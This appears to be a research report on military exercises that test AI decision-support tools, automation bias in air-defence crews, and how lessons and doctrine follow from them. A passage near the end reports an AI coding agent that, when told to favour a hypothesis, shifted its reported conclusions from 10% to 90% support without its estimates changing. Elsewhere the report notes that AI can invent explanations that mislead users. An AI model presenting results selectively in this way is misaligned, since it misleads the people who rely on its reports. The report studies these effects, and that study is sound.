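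The latest DASH trial with a published account took place in July 2026. A Space Force Guardian led a single crew that included Air Force battle managers. The organisers made the scenarios more demanding and changed the rules of engagement during play. Software measured runs with and without the companies' tools in real time. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* gives no figures for speed or errors, so the numbers from DASH 3 remain the most detailed.

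Elizabeth Frost of the Air Force Research Laboratory said the data confirmed that battle managers face the same basic mental challenges in every domain, because both airmen and Guardians must absorb a lot of information and set priorities quickly. A Space Force major went further and called the two services' decision-making challenges "identical".

Two services can respond differently to the same challenge, as the US Army and Navy did with similar air-defence systems. A mixed crew makes one joint decision, so it cannot show what a crew of only Space Force Guardians would have done with the same recommendation. The organisers would need separate crews to test the major's view. The Air Force told DefenseScoop that it hopes to invite every service to future events, so the organisers may soon have the people to do this.

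### Comprehensive Shield 2025

A Norwegian and Swedish experiment came closer to comparing separate groups. It took place in June 2025 during Comprehensive Shield, a three-week staff exercise for master's students at the Norwegian Defence University College. Three teams planned an operation from the same scenario, as described in Swedish Defence University's *AI tested in military operational planning exercise*:

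- One team followed NATO's standard planning method without AI.
- Another followed the same method with an AI decision-support system.
- A third used the AI system with a method that combines systems thinking and design.

Of the two teams with AI, the one that followed NATO's method consulted it continuously and found that it gradually deepened their understanding of the problem and reduced their mental workload. The design team used it less, mainly because the tool's format did not suit how they worked.

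This is the clearest published example of military groups using the same AI system in different ways. It also suggests that the groups differed for a reason other than trust. The design team may not have doubted the tool's advice, but found that it wasn't relevant to the questions they were working on. Two allies whose staffs plan differently could have the same problem with a system built around one country's procedures.

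Students at the US Marine Corps Command and Staff College used a language model in several planning exercises. Drawing on those exercises, a War on the Rocks article argues that planning teams took their present form before generative AI existed, and that the new tools may play only a minor role unless the teams adapt.

Because only one team used each method, the experiment cannot separate the effects of the method from those of the people using it. The design team may have included more students who disliked computers, or a leader who preferred a whiteboard. The teams also worked with the AI interactively, so they would have asked it different things and received different answers. The experiment compared planning methods and did not compare Swedes with Norwegians.

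The university describes the results but gives no scores for the quality of the plans or the time they took. Its article mentions likely joint publications, but no full analysis appears to be out yet. One of the researchers, Peter Bovet Emanuel, spoke at an Estonian defence conference about a joint Swedish and Norwegian exercise, probably this one. According to TalTech's *Who makes the decision on the battlefield* (2026), he said that an AI planning tool had proved more efficient than its human users. He also argued that developers should define measures such as speed, precision, mental workload and reliability before they build a system. Without such definitions, "more efficient" could mean that the tool wrote plans faster or wrote better ones.

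The next Comprehensive Shield, in April 2026, had a stronger design, but the published account mentions no AI. About 300 people worked in a simulated NATO headquarters. Roughly half of the staff groups had a short team-building session on the first day, and the others were the control group. Swedish Defence University's *Military staff exercise provides unique research opportunities* (2026) says the researchers surveyed participants before and during the exercise and plan to submit an article by the end of the year.

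The same arrangement could test AI by giving a recorded recommendation to only half of the groups. With many groups on each side, one strong personality would matter less than it did in 2025. If some groups were entirely Swedish and others entirely Norwegian, the researchers could also compare the countries. Separating officers by country might conflict with the purpose of the exercise, which is to teach officers from different countries to work together.

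Another Swedish project had two groups but published no comparison of them. The Swedish Defence Research Agency adapted a language model to the Swedish method for planning under time pressure and tried it with 71 participants in two studies, one on a specialist officer programme and the other on an army tactics course. Nordic Defence Sector's *FOI AI can support military planning* reports the results of both studies together. Participants found the tool useful for searching and summarising orders and manuals but poor with maps, and many said that checking its answers took too long. The combined results do not show whether one course checked the answers more carefully than the other.

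### NATO's exercises with Maven and other AI

NATO has used AI in several large exercises, but often to run the exercise or speed up its paperwork. NATO says that during Steadfast Deterrence 2026 it tested whether Maven could automate event scripting and the opposing force's responses. In that role, the AI creates the situation trainees face rather than advising them on it. This could still help organisers of exercises that give different units the same AI outputs, because they need many realistic events.

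Steadfast Duel 2025, a week-long test of headquarters staffs, also included AI experiments. Kucukaksoy and Lester (2025), in *STEADFAST DUEL 2025*, call it NATO's largest command post exercise. The many staffs in an exercise of that size have different jobs, so a land headquarters and an air headquarters that receive the same warning should often respond differently.

NATO's Joint Warfare Centre in Norway ran a smaller experiment in November 2025 called Frontlines of Rasputitsa, its first war game with AI. The centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) describes the game's three phases. When language models played the whole game alone, they produced a coherent story but made critical procedural mistakes. When they assisted human players, they taught the rules well but applied them less accurately. The designers then rewrote the rules in a more structured format, and the models followed them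 much better.

The change between the last two phases came from the format of the rules. As with the reworked spreadsheets in DASH 3, the way organisers present material to the software can affect the quality of its output. But the experiment compared versions of an AI setup, so it did not test how different staffs respond.

In the Oxford Brookes experiment with Maven, an AI agent recommended keeping a radar aircraft away from a Russian bomber and destroyer, and placing it higher and further back under the protection of a British warship. Several national staffs could judge a recommendation like this separately, but the experiment was moving too fast for that. Colonel David told Forces News that engineers had built a new workflow overnight for generating orders. He also said that NATO was starting to connect its Maven system to those of member countries, including Britain, Poland and Sweden.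 Connecting the systems may make it easier to send one saved recommendation to all of them.

Like the DASH trials, *Evaluation of AI Agent Accelerated Cyber Operations Planning* compares machines with people. It compares plans by AI agents with plans that leading experts made during Locked Shields 2025, a NATO exercise in defending computer networks, and focuses on two critical decisions that the leader of such an operation must make. Researchers would need the same kind of data, a set of expert plans for one situation, to study differences between the experts' teams, with or without AI.

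### France's Arcadia beside Maven

France is developing its own AI command system, Arcadia, with French and European companies including Mistral, Thales and Airbus. General Patrick Justel, deputy chief of the French Army staff, called it "our response to Maven" and asked whether France should adopt Maven "blindly" or look for other solutions (Ruitenberg, 2026, *France to test its own AI-powered battlefield command in June NATO exercise*). The army had already used Arcadia in exercises in France and Romania, and planned to test it with allies that June at the Coalition Warrior Interoperability Exercise in Poland.

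The argument before the exercise was about technical standards. Justel said that Arcadia met NATO's rules for connecting different countries' networks and that Maven did not incorporate them. Palantir replied that Maven complied with the principles behind those rules and that work towards official certification was under way. Neither side was discussing whether a French officer and an American one would interpret a recommendation the same way.

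The exercise involved more than 4,000 participants from over 40 countries and more than 30,000 tests. The NATO Joint Force Training Centre's account, *CWIX 2026. Interoperability That Delivers* (2026), does not mention Arcadia. France showed Arcadia to the press in September, and Lausson (2026) reports in *Je pense qu'il faut refuser de dépendre de solutions américaines* that it will not enter service before the end of 2027. No published result appears to compare staffs using Arcadia with staffs using Maven.

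Such a comparison would be hard to interpret. If a French staff using Arcadia held fire and an American staff using Maven did not, the software, the staffs or both could be responsible. The organisers could separate these causes by recording each system's output on the same case and showing both outputs to both staffs. The difference would come from the staffs if the French held fire whichever output they saw, and from the software if both staffs held fire only after seeing Arcadia's output.

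### Joint tests by government AI institutes

Since 2024, an international network of government AI institutes has held similar civilian exercises, in which several national teams run the same tests on the same models. Britain, Japan, Singapore and other countries set up the network to study the safety of advanced AI.

In one exercise led by Singapore, teams tested two models in ten languages. They translated a shared set of prompts to see whether the models would help with harmful requests, such as committing a crime or violating someone's privacy. People and a language model then rated whether the answers were safe. The models' safeguards worked better in some languages than in others, and the language model's ratings also matched the human ratings more closely in some languages.

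The institutes wanted to improve their testing methods, so they paid attention to disagreements between judges that a military trial might have averaged away. But a model answers the same prompt differently in Japanese and in French, so the Japanese and French reviewers were judging different material. If one group rated more answers unsafe, the answers may have been worse or the reviewers stricter. The institutes could check this by translating a sample of answers and having every team judge those as well. A coalition whose staffs read AI output in their own languages would need the same check.

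### How the exercises compare

None of these exercises is known to have met all three conditions for a same-input exercise. Armed forces may hold classified results from exercises that did. In the table, "unclear" means that the available accounts do not give enough information to tell.

| Exercise | Identical inputs | Several independent units | Same AI output | Differences between units published |
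|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | No, scenarios were similar | No, one mixed staff | No | No |
| DASH 2, summer 2025 | Unclear | Partly, teams with and without AI | No, several tools | Only between people and AI |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Partly, one shared briefing | No, operators rotated | No, several tools | Only between people and AI |
| Capstone 2025 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | None known |
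| MASH, May 2026 | Unclear | No, services worked together | No, tools changed during the event | No |
| DASH, July 2026 | Unclear | No, one mixed crew | No, several tools | No |
| Comprehensive Shield 2025 | Partly, one scenario | Partly, one team per method | No, same tool but interactive use | Yes, in words only |
| Swedish planning-tool studies | Unclear | Partly, two courses | Unclear | No |
| Steadfast Duel 2025 and Steadfast Deterrence 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | None known |
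| Frontlines of Rasputitsa, November 2025 | No, rule formats changed | No | No | No |
| NATO experiment at Oxford Brookes, 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | None known |
| Arcadia at the 2026 interoperability exercise | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | None known |
| AI institutes' ten-language test | Partly, translated prompts | Partly, national teams | No, answers differed by language | Yes, by language |

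## Finding the cause of a difference and judging whether it is a fault

Unit A accepted 12 of the 20 wrong labels and Unit B accepted two. Suppose the units are crews from two services. Unit A's procedure lets an operator confirm a label with one click, while Unit B's requires a second crew member to look at the track's history first. The difference in procedure is the most obvious explanation, but the crews also went to different schools, and the exercise display may look more like the one Unit B uses on duty. If organisers misidentify the cause, they could spend a year retraining people who only needed a better checklist.

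### Screen and voice logs

The organisers can start by lining up the two crews' recordings from the moment a label appears and finding the first point at which they differ. For example, if the AI wrongly labels an aircraft hostile, Unit A's operator might read out "hostile" after four seconds, and the commander might accept it five seconds later. Unit B's operator might say "the system thinks hostile" and open the track history, which shows the aircraft taking off from a civil airport. What the crews say after that is less useful for finding the cause, because much of it follows from this first difference.

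Logs also show whether a crew never opened the track history or opened it and dismissed what it showed. A required check might help a crew that never looked, but one that drew the wrong conclusion needs to learn what the history means.

People's accounts of what they did cannot replace the logs. *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (Breznau, Rinke and colleagues, 2022) reports a many-analyst study, in which separate research teams analysed the same data to answer the same question. When the organisers checked the teams' code, they could not reproduce some of the results, either because of coding mistakes or because the code did not match the analysis the team had intended. Some teams' conclusions changed as a result. A crew may also sincerely say that it followed the checklist when the log shows a missing step.

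A well-written report can also hide the cause of a difference. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), AI agents with different assigned personas often drew opposing conclusions from the same data, yet 78% of their reports passed review by a majority of independent human experts. Officers who read only the written accounts of two crews in an engagement might likewise find both convincing.

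### Separate debriefs

Organisers should question each crew before it learns the correct answers or what the others did. If a crew hears that everyone else held fire, it may start to defend its decision or remember doubts it never had. Crew members should also write their answers alone before they talk to each other.

It helps to ask the crew about one track at a time while they watch their own recording. Useful questions include "What did you take this label to mean?", "What would have changed your mind?" and "What did you look for and not find?", because each answer can point to a cause that organisers can test.

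*Subjective evidence evaluation survey for many-analysts studies* argues for collecting teams' insights and concerns as well as their results. It points out that looking at results alone assumes, among other things, that every team accepts the quality of the data. A crew that finds the simulated radar unrealistic may ignore the whole screen, and the organisers could mistake this for distrust of the AI.

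Crews may also disagree because they are answering different questions. *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight* (Engzell, 2023) makes this criticism of the many-analyst study, because its teams could choose among several measures of immigration and six areas of social policy. *Reply to Engzell* (Breznau and Rinke, 2023) answers that the study was meant to imitate a common research situation, in which people have a hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it. Military tasks are often loosely worded too, but if one crew takes "hostile" to mean "belongs to the enemy" and another takes it to mean "dangerous enough to fire at", a clearer definition might end the disagreement.

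Breznau and colleagues also had participants rank descriptions of other teams' methods before seeing those teams' results. Organisers could similarly show each crew an anonymous description of the other's procedure. If Unit A's crew says that checking the track history would take too long, the organisers can time the check. The crews should meet for a joint after-action review, a structured discussion of what happened, why, and what to change, only after these steps.

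### Swap trials

A debrief produces possible explanations, and a swap trial tests one of them. Each crew works through a new but comparable set of cases under the other unit's procedure, while the display and the AI output stay the same. The table gives three possible results for Units A and B, as the number of wrong labels accepted out of 20:

| Result | Unit A, own procedure | Unit A, B's procedure | Unit B, A's procedure | Unit B, own procedure |
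|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap follows the procedure | 12 | 3 | 11 | 2 |
| Gap stays with the crew | 12 | 11 | 3 | 2 |
| Only one combination fails | 12 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

If the procedure causes the gap, changing the procedure shifts either crew's score by nine labels, while changing the crew shifts it by one. Unit A's service should then rewrite the one-click procedure, because retraining the crew would do little to narrow the gap.

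If the gap stays with the crew, Unit B's checklist hardly helps Unit A. Unit A's members may follow the steps without understanding what a track history shows, so the organisers should look at training. Training may not be the cause, though, because crews also differ in their experience, personalities and commanders. Retraining half of the service's crews and then retesting all of them would help show whether it is.

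In the last row, Unit B's crew checks the history out of habit, while Unit A's crew checks it only when told to. Either a new procedure or better training would fix the problem. A new procedure is probably quicker, but training might also help in situations that the checklist does not cover.

The organisers also need to look at correct labels. If Unit A accepts fewer wrong labels under Unit B's procedure but rejects many more correct ones, the procedure may only have made the unit more cautious.

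Practice can distort the result, so some crews should repeat the exercise under their own procedure. If their wrong labels fall from 12 to nine, practice probably accounts for three of the nine errors that Unit A eliminated. Half of the crews should start with the borrowed procedure, after enough time to learn it. But a crew that has learned to check the history may keep checking it after returning to one-click approval. If that happens, the organisers can compare only the first rounds, which requires more crews.

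Testing the effect of a display requires a separate trial in which the crew and procedure stay the same. If the display and procedure both change, either could have caused a difference in the results. One crew from each service is also too few to justify changing a service's manual, however large the difference between the crews.

Researchers can make such swaps far more cheaply with AI agents than with people. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) describes giving many agents the same data and hypothesis while varying the underlying model and the wording of the instructions. Military organisers could use agents to choose which changes to test, but they would still have to run the trial with crews.

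### How little recorded choices explain

Without a swap trial, organisers have to look for the cause in whatever they recorded about each crew. Many-analyst studies show that this search can fail badly. Breznau and colleagues gave 73 teams the same survey data and asked whether more immigration reduces public support for social policies. The teams' estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. They reached 89 conclusions, rejecting the hypothesis in 54, supporting it in 23 and judging in 12 that the data could not test it.

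The organisers had recorded 107 common choices, such as which countries a team included, and information about the researchers' skills and beliefs. Their preferred model left unexplained 95.2% of the total variance in the estimates and 82.4% of the variance between teams. They attributed most of the variation to small decisions that researchers hardly notice making.

In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the human results using 15 of the most influential choices. These choices explained about 4% of the total variance and 20% of the variance between teams' typical results.

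The reanalysis also shows how easily a small sample can mislead. With only 20 of the teams, the same 15 choices seemed to explain about 81% of the variance between them, because the model was fitting chance patterns. The problem would be worse in an exercise with 12 crews, where five characteristics assigned by coin toss would, on average, "explain" 5/11, or 45%, of the variance in the crews' average scores, and eleven would normally explain all of it. Organisers should therefore name one or two suspected causes before they see the results, and then test those.

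Even a specific suspected cause can be hard to confirm. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, reported that teams who favoured immigration found more positive effects than teams who opposed it. Five design choices accounted for about two-thirds of the gap. The original study had found no such link, and Borjas and Breznau attributed this to its statistical model, which adjusted for the design choices. If beliefs affect results through those choices, adjusting for the choices hides that effect.

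Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, objected that the finding depended on a coding error, which had in effect excluded 80 data points from four teams that contradicted it. When they corrected the error, the link was no longer statistically significant. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, denied that there was a coding error and stood by their conclusions. Experiments that assign beliefs to AI agents have not settled the matter either. Agents in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* reproduced 72% of the human gap, but Alizadeh and colleagues detected no shift in the estimates when they told their agents to hold anti-immigration views.

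If including or excluding four teams out of 71 can change whether a cause seems to exist, one unusual crew out of 12 can do the same, so organisers should repeat their analysis with each crew left out in turn.

The argument over adjustment also applies to Units A and B. Suppose Unit A's service has long taught its people to trust software, and wrote the one-click procedure for that reason. A statistical model that adjusts for procedure may then show no effect of service, while one that omits it may show a large effect. Both can be right, because the first estimates the difference that would remain if the services shared a procedure and the second estimates the whole difference between them. A swap trial avoids part of the problem because the organisers choose the procedure.

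Analysts can produce different estimates and still reach the same conclusion. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports on reanalyses of 100 published studies, each by at least five analysts. In 34% of the reanalyses the numerical result was nearly the same as the original, but 74% reached the same conclusion and 2% found the opposite effect. Two staffs may likewise rate a threat at 60 and 75 but give the same order, and a swap trial to find the cause may then not be worth running.

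### Which differences are faults

A difference between units may not need correcting, even when its cause is known. A contingent that holds fire because its government forbids that kind of attack has acted correctly. To confirm that this restriction is the reason, organisers can check whether the contingent holds fire only in the cases the restriction covers.

Some national rules are easy to mistake for habits. According to a Joint Chiefs of Staff paper on legal authorities, an authority can define how an action is carried out as well as what the action is, so a slow approval step may be a legal duty. A national caveat can excuse a contingent's decision not to fire, but if the contingent mistook an airliner for a fighter, it still made an identification error.

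Other differences are sensible adaptations to a mission. In *From Reliability to Fit*, Pfaff (2026), of the US Army War College, argues that armed forces should treat adaptation as normal rather than as evidence of failure. Pfaff borrows a distinction between puzzles, which have a right answer, and mysteries, which do not. Whether a vehicle is a tank is a puzzle, and a unit that keeps getting it wrong has a problem. What an enemy commander intends may be a mystery, and two staffs that prepare for different possibilities may both be acting reasonably.

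Organisers can test whether a unit has adapted to its mission by swapping the units' missions. Unit B's caution would suit a battery beside a civil air route. The caution is an adaptation if the crew accepts labels more readily when defending a ship under missile attack, and probably a habit if it stays just as cautious. An adaptation can also persist after the mission changes, as the Patriot crews' reliance on automatic fire did in 2003.

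No rule or mission explains the remaining variation. Some of it may arise because a crew interprets the same output differently on different occasions, which organisers can detect by repeating cases in disguise. Lasting differences deserve more attention, particularly when lives depend on them, but organisers should remember that the many-analyst studies left much of the variation unexplained. A crew may have a good reason that nobody recorded, so organisers should let it explain before anyone calls the difference a fault, and then test the explanation.

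### Common practice or variety

The first reason to remove unexplained differences is predictability. A pilot who crosses three air-defence sectors needs to know what each crew will do, and a commander cannot plan without knowing how neighbouring units will react. The second reason is fairness, because whether a strike hits a building should not depend on which headquarters received the file.

The argument for variety is that if all units trust the same system, they will fail together. Alizadeh and colleagues cite earlier research on "algorithmic monoculture", in which many decision-makers rely on the same model and so can make the same errors. A good safety record may increase this risk. Pfaff cites the argument that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop watching it closely.

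Much of this dispute turns on whether units act separately or check each other. Suppose three crews each have a 30% chance of accepting a wrong "hostile" label:

| | Crews always decide alike | Crews decide independently |
|---|---|---|
| At least one accepts the label | 30% | 66% |
| All three accept the label | 30% | 3% |

If any crew can fire on its own, a friendly aircraft is safer when the crews decide alike, because it faces one risk instead of three. If all three must agree before anyone fires, deciding independently cuts the risk to a tenth. Real crews with the same AI output would fall somewhere between the two columns.

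Supporters of variety can reply that a common practice may be a bad one. If every crew adopted Unit A's one-click procedure, they would act predictably and treat similar cases equally, but they would all accept most of the wrong labels. Supporters of common practice can answer that variety doesn't protect a crew with a minute to decide, because it has no time to consult two others. Some variety is also just a difference in quality, such as one crew being careless, which benefits nobody.

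It is less clear whether AI itself makes people's work more alike. Alizadeh and colleagues gave the immigration task 20 times each to two AI coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, and scored how many choices each pair of statistical models shared, from 0 for none to 1 for all. Codex's models were much more alike than the human teams' (a median of 0.70, against about 0.45), but Claude Code's were about as varied as the humans'. Both agents chose from a narrower range of countries than the human teams did. A quarter of the human teams in the comparison included Eastern Europe, compared with 10% of Claude Code's runs and 5% of Codex's. Overall variety did not fall with both agents, but both could still overlook the same options. The agents worked alone, so the study does not show whether people's work becomes more alike when they all read the same AI output.

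One compromise is to have units check a label in different ways but require the same amount of evidence before they act. Alizadeh and colleagues similarly want research to combine varied methods with discipline in drawing conclusions. When they told Claude Code to pick the results that best fitted the hypothesis, the share of its runs that supported the hypothesis rose from 10% to 90%, though its estimates barely changed. The same instruction changed Codex's conclusions much less.

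They attribute the change in Claude Code mainly to plans that had no rule for what counted as support. But 18 of the 20 runs supported the hypothesis and only 12 had no rule, so at least six of the eight runs with a rule supported it too. Writing down a rule was evidently not enough when the agent could choose or reinterpret it. For a military unit, a higher level of command should set the crew's standard of evidence, and the logs should show whether the crew met it. Crews could still use different sensors, or have one member judge the track before seeing the label.

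### Differences that allies know about

A coalition has less freedom to standardise than a single service, since some members might not send forces without their caveats. But a difference is much less dangerous if everyone knows about it before the battle.

According to the Center for Army Lessons Learned, the staff who coach multinational units in training see value in those units learning each other's capabilities, limitations and national caveats early. The International Institute of Humanitarian Law designed its handbook on rules of engagement to help any group of countries understand each other better while their forces continue to comply with national policy.

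A same-input exercise could reveal facts that no list of caveats contains. It might show that one contingent accepts a 72% label within ten seconds, while another always asks for a second sensor and takes two minutes. The commander could then assign the slower contingent to the sector beside the civil air route and the faster one to the sector where missiles are likely. If the two had to share a sector, the commander could decide beforehand whose identification would count. An enemy could also exploit these facts, for example by timing an attack to arrive within those two minutes, so the allies would need to share them privately.

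## Turning findings into training, certification and doctrine

Suppose that in a swap trial, Unit A's crew accepts 12 of 20 wrong labels using its own one-click procedure, but only three using Unit B's, in which a second person checks the track history. This would show that the one-click procedure caused most of the crew's errors. The crew can change its habits the next day, but the rest of its service will keep approving labels with one click until someone rewrites the procedure, teaches the new one and checks that it works.

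### From one finding to a new procedure

The after-action review should state its findings so that people who were not there can understand them. For example, it could say that a crew accepted 60% of wrong labels with one-click approval and 15% with a second check that took eight seconds. A training officer can do more with that than with "crews trusted the AI too much." The report should also give the software version and the number of crews. One crew's result justifies running a larger trial before writing a new manual.

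In the United States, such a report can enter a system that the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff oversees. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Lessons Learned Program* lists five phases: discovery, validation, resolution, evaluation and dissemination. After the exercise revealed the problem, analysts would check whether other crews showed the same pattern. The service would then change the procedure, test the change and share the result.

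The programme covers eight kinds of remedy, including doctrine, training, equipment and personnel. The kind of remedy largely determines who decides and how long it takes. A commander can order a second check within days, and a training command can add a lesson to its next course. Changing the screen depends on the office that buys the software and on its contractor, and changing joint doctrine requires several services to agree on a text.

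Once findings are collected, someone has to act on them. American reviewers noted in 1985 that nobody had made progress on a lessons system that an earlier review had recommended. They wanted a system that recorded observations, shared them and made sure that someone resolved the problems.

The retest should include crews that have not changed anything, to allow for the effect of practice. If a service has eight crews available, four could adopt the second check while four keep one-click approval, and all eight could judge new cases with 20 wrong labels. If judgments by the same crew again have a correlation of 0.1, each group's 80 judgments provide about as much information as 28 independent ones, so a gap between the groups of less than about 26 percentage points could be due to chance. The retest could therefore clearly show a fall from 60% to 15%, but not one from 60% to 45%.

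### Lessons and standards in NATO

NATO's Joint Analysis and Lessons Learned Centre in Lisbon studies operations and exercises and helps members share what they find. NATO calls a finding a "lesson identified" until someone has carried out the remedy and confirmed that it works, and a "lesson learned" after that. The centre can recommend a remedy such as a second check, but the headquarters or country concerned has to introduce it.

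The alliance sets common practice through standardisation agreements, in which members commit to a shared procedure, definition or technical standard. Specialists from member countries draft the text. Each government then decides whether to ratify it and may attach reservations, so the process can take years and still leave differences between members.

AI software changes much faster. NATO's Maven took six months to get initial security accreditation and a year to get full approval, while accreditation on American networks can take 18 months, according to CSET. Tucker (2026) reports in *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* that NATO operators built and deployed AI agents during an exercise in November 2026. An agreement that prescribed where to click on a particular screen could be out of date before the last member ratified it. Members would do better to agree on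 things that change slowly, such as the meaning of "hostile" and how to record a crew's first answer, and leave the steps for using each screen to local instructions.

CSIS recommends that NATO's committees use lessons from members' experiments and war games as they develop AI standards. NATO could also put a finding into its next exercise. NATO Allied Command Transformation, which is responsible for modernising the alliance's forces, has a 2026 project that uses Maven to help design and control exercises. An officer at the Joint Warfare Centre says its staff are learning to use Maven and working on using AI to build exercises. The staff could save this year's most revealing errors, change the surface details and reuse the errors as events in next year's exercises.

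### Matching the remedy to the finding

Different findings call for different remedies, and the retest should look for side effects as well as improvement:

| Finding | Remedy to try first | Result to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Crew accepts too many wrong labels | Practice with planted errors | Fewer wrong labels accepted, without many more correct ones rejected |
| Crew rejects too many correct labels | Feedback on how often the AI is right | More correct labels accepted, without many more wrong ones |
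| Crews understand a term differently | A common definition on the screen | Closer agreement on what the term means |
| Software hides evidence or uses a poor cut-off | A new display or threshold | The same crews do better with the new version |
| Countries have different legal limits | A coalition annex | Each contingent can predict what its neighbours will do |

The evidence for practising with planted errors comes more from experience than from controlled trials. Hawley, drawing on decades of work with Patriot, argues that crews become expert by facing "tough cases" in hands-on training. The West Point cadets followed wrong advice less often than civilians did, but the study compared two existing groups and did not test a training course.

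Planted errors may also just make a crew suspicious. Suppose that, after training, Unit A accepts only four of the 20 wrong labels instead of 12. If it has become more cautious but no better at telling correct labels from wrong ones, its *d′* is still 1.71, and it will accept only about 65 of the 80 correct labels instead of 78 and get 81 tracks right, down from 86. If it has learned to recognize errors and still accepts 76 correct labels, it will get 92 right. Reporting only the fall from 12 to four would make the course look equally successful in both cases.

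Kahn and colleagues similarly suggested after the West Point study that reducing automation bias might not reduce algorithm aversion. Their counts of rejected correct advice are doubtful, but the warning is reasonable because the two errors can have different causes.

The evidence for feedback is stronger for a crew that rejects too many correct labels. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, feedback helped people tell a reliable AI from an unreliable one, though the participants were discussing reasoning questions, not deciding whether to fire. An instructor could show Unit B that 12 of the 30 labels it rejected were correct. This is more useful than saying the software is 80% accurate, because it concerns the cases in which the crew relied on its own judgment.

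The 1,202-person experiment on NATO's scale supports printing numerical ranges beside probability words, at least for understanding. Adding an explanation to the screen is riskier. CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making* (2025) warns that language models can invent reasons that match what the user expects, and cites research in which such explanations made people more likely to accept wrong recommendations. A new display therefore needs testing with planted errors, even if crews say they prefer it.

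Thresholds can vary with the situation. CSET cites the US Navy's Close-in Weapons System, a gun that defends ships at short range. It can fire autonomously, but crews enable that setting only under strict conditions and follow a well-known protocol to do so. A headquarters could similarly allow one-click approval during a missile attack but require a second check in airspace with civil traffic.

### A coalition annex

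Lawful differences between countries belong in an annex to the coalition's operation order, where every commander can see them before the fighting starts. Oktenli (2026), in *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question*, proposes something similar for shared autonomous systems. Before the allies field one, each country would declare in machine-readable form the threshold at which it permits a lethal action. Oktenli worries that two allies may share a system that acts faster than people can review it, with no agreement on whose threshold applies or who is accountable.

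The proposal would also help with slower decision-support systems, because software could warn a planner when a contingent cannot accept a task. But a country's threshold may depend on the situation, so a single declared number would leave out much that matters. Governments may also prefer to keep their limits vague, for political reasons or to make them harder for an enemy to predict.

The annex could record both what a government declares it permits and what its crews do in exercises. If a contingent may act at 80% but its crews usually wait for a second sensor, the commander needs to know about the delay as well as the legal limit. The measured figures should be labelled with a date and software version, since they will change sooner than the law does.

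### Qualified operators and certified units

CSET wants armed forces to require qualifications for using an AI-DSS. Training would begin with study and experiments in safe settings and move on to practical experience. Operators whose systems support lethal decisions could also take a demanding exam designed for the system. The unit's commander would then formally designate them as qualified for their role. CSET names a programme at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery for the US government, as an early leader in qualifying and certifying users.

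A crew of qualified people can still fail to catch errors, as happened on the Vincennes when several sailors repeated the same false reading. CSET therefore also proposes that leaders certify whether a whole organisation can use the system to carry out its commander's intent. It wants these assessments to be frequent or even continuous, because conditions keep changing. Units would record how they use the software and share performance figures with data scientists and testing specialists.

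A same-input exercise could provide part of the certification test, but the result of a single session would often be wrong. Suppose a crew passes if it accepts no more than two of 20 wrong labels. A crew that accepts 10% of wrong labels in the long run would fail about 32% of the time by chance, and one that accepts 20% would pass about 21% of the time. With four sessions in a year and a limit of 11 accepted out of 80 wrong labels, both error rates would fall to about 10%. This is a practical argument for CSET's continuous cycle, though it assumes that the crew's membership stays the same all year.

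CSET's other two proposals apply between tests. The first is that each unit have a responsible-AI officer, comparable to a safety officer, who would advise operators, pass on new guidance and report incidents. The second is a central collection of these reports that operators and researchers could search. When CSET published its proposals in 2025, the Pentagon was still developing a process for documenting harm from AI.

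Incident reports and exercises would complement each other. Reports reveal errors that no organiser would have invented, but they rarely mention the crews that noticed an error and carried on, so they cannot show how often crews miss it. If an officer reports that the software mistook a fishing boat for a launcher, organisers can turn the incident into an exercise case, give it to 12 crews and count how many accept the label.

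The responsible-AI officer would be in an awkward position, having to report the mistakes of colleagues and perhaps of the commander. Outside evaluators could report more freely. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) recommends that the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office pay for data and evaluation teams at the combatant commands, and collect and spread good practice from units that already use the software. NATO may need similar help, since the team behind its Maven task force has only eight people, according to AFCEA, an association for defence communications specialists.

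Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco also recommend developing good practice by using new tools in command centres during real operations. This would show how the tools perform under pressure, but nobody knows the correct answers at the time, and a mistake could kill someone. Before a force relies on operations for this learning, it should at least run an exercise to find out how its crews respond to wrong outputs.

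The first recommendation in CSET's 2026 report on coalitions is to build and calibrate confidence in AI-DSS. Calibrating confidence may require lowering it, but if a training programme measured success by the number of officers using Maven, Unit A's readiness to accept labels would count as an achievement. *AI and autonomy in contested operations* (Daniels, 2026) likewise separates acquiring military AI from building troops' trust in it and their ability to use it responsibly.

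### Patriot after 2003

The US Army's response to the Patriot shootdowns is a long test of whether an armed force can change how its crews use automation. In 2004 Major General Michael Vane was the commander at Fort Bliss, where the Army trained its air-defence crews. He described their work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", and asked how to make people vigilant at the right time. His question led to a review by the Army Research Laboratory, where Hawley worked.

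Hawley warned of problems with this kind of automation in a 1992 paper. He says an Army investigator who read it 12 years later told him that it had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in Iraq, though Hawley has an interest in having been right. He also says that after the 1991 Gulf War, the Army gave its crews less training and staffed them with less experienced people.

The review concluded that the Army had trusted the system naively and had not prepared crews to supervise it. The Army had also failed to recognise that supervising a nearly autonomous system is a different job from operating one by hand. Hawley later set out three requirements for using such systems prudently:

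1. Users must accept that the system can be wrong, and learn from experience in which situations to trust it.
2. Crews need long, hands-on training with difficult cases.
3. Developers must test the system with people early enough to change the design.

The Defense Science Board also wanted operators to be more involved in controlling a Patriot battery, which meant changing software and displays as well as training.

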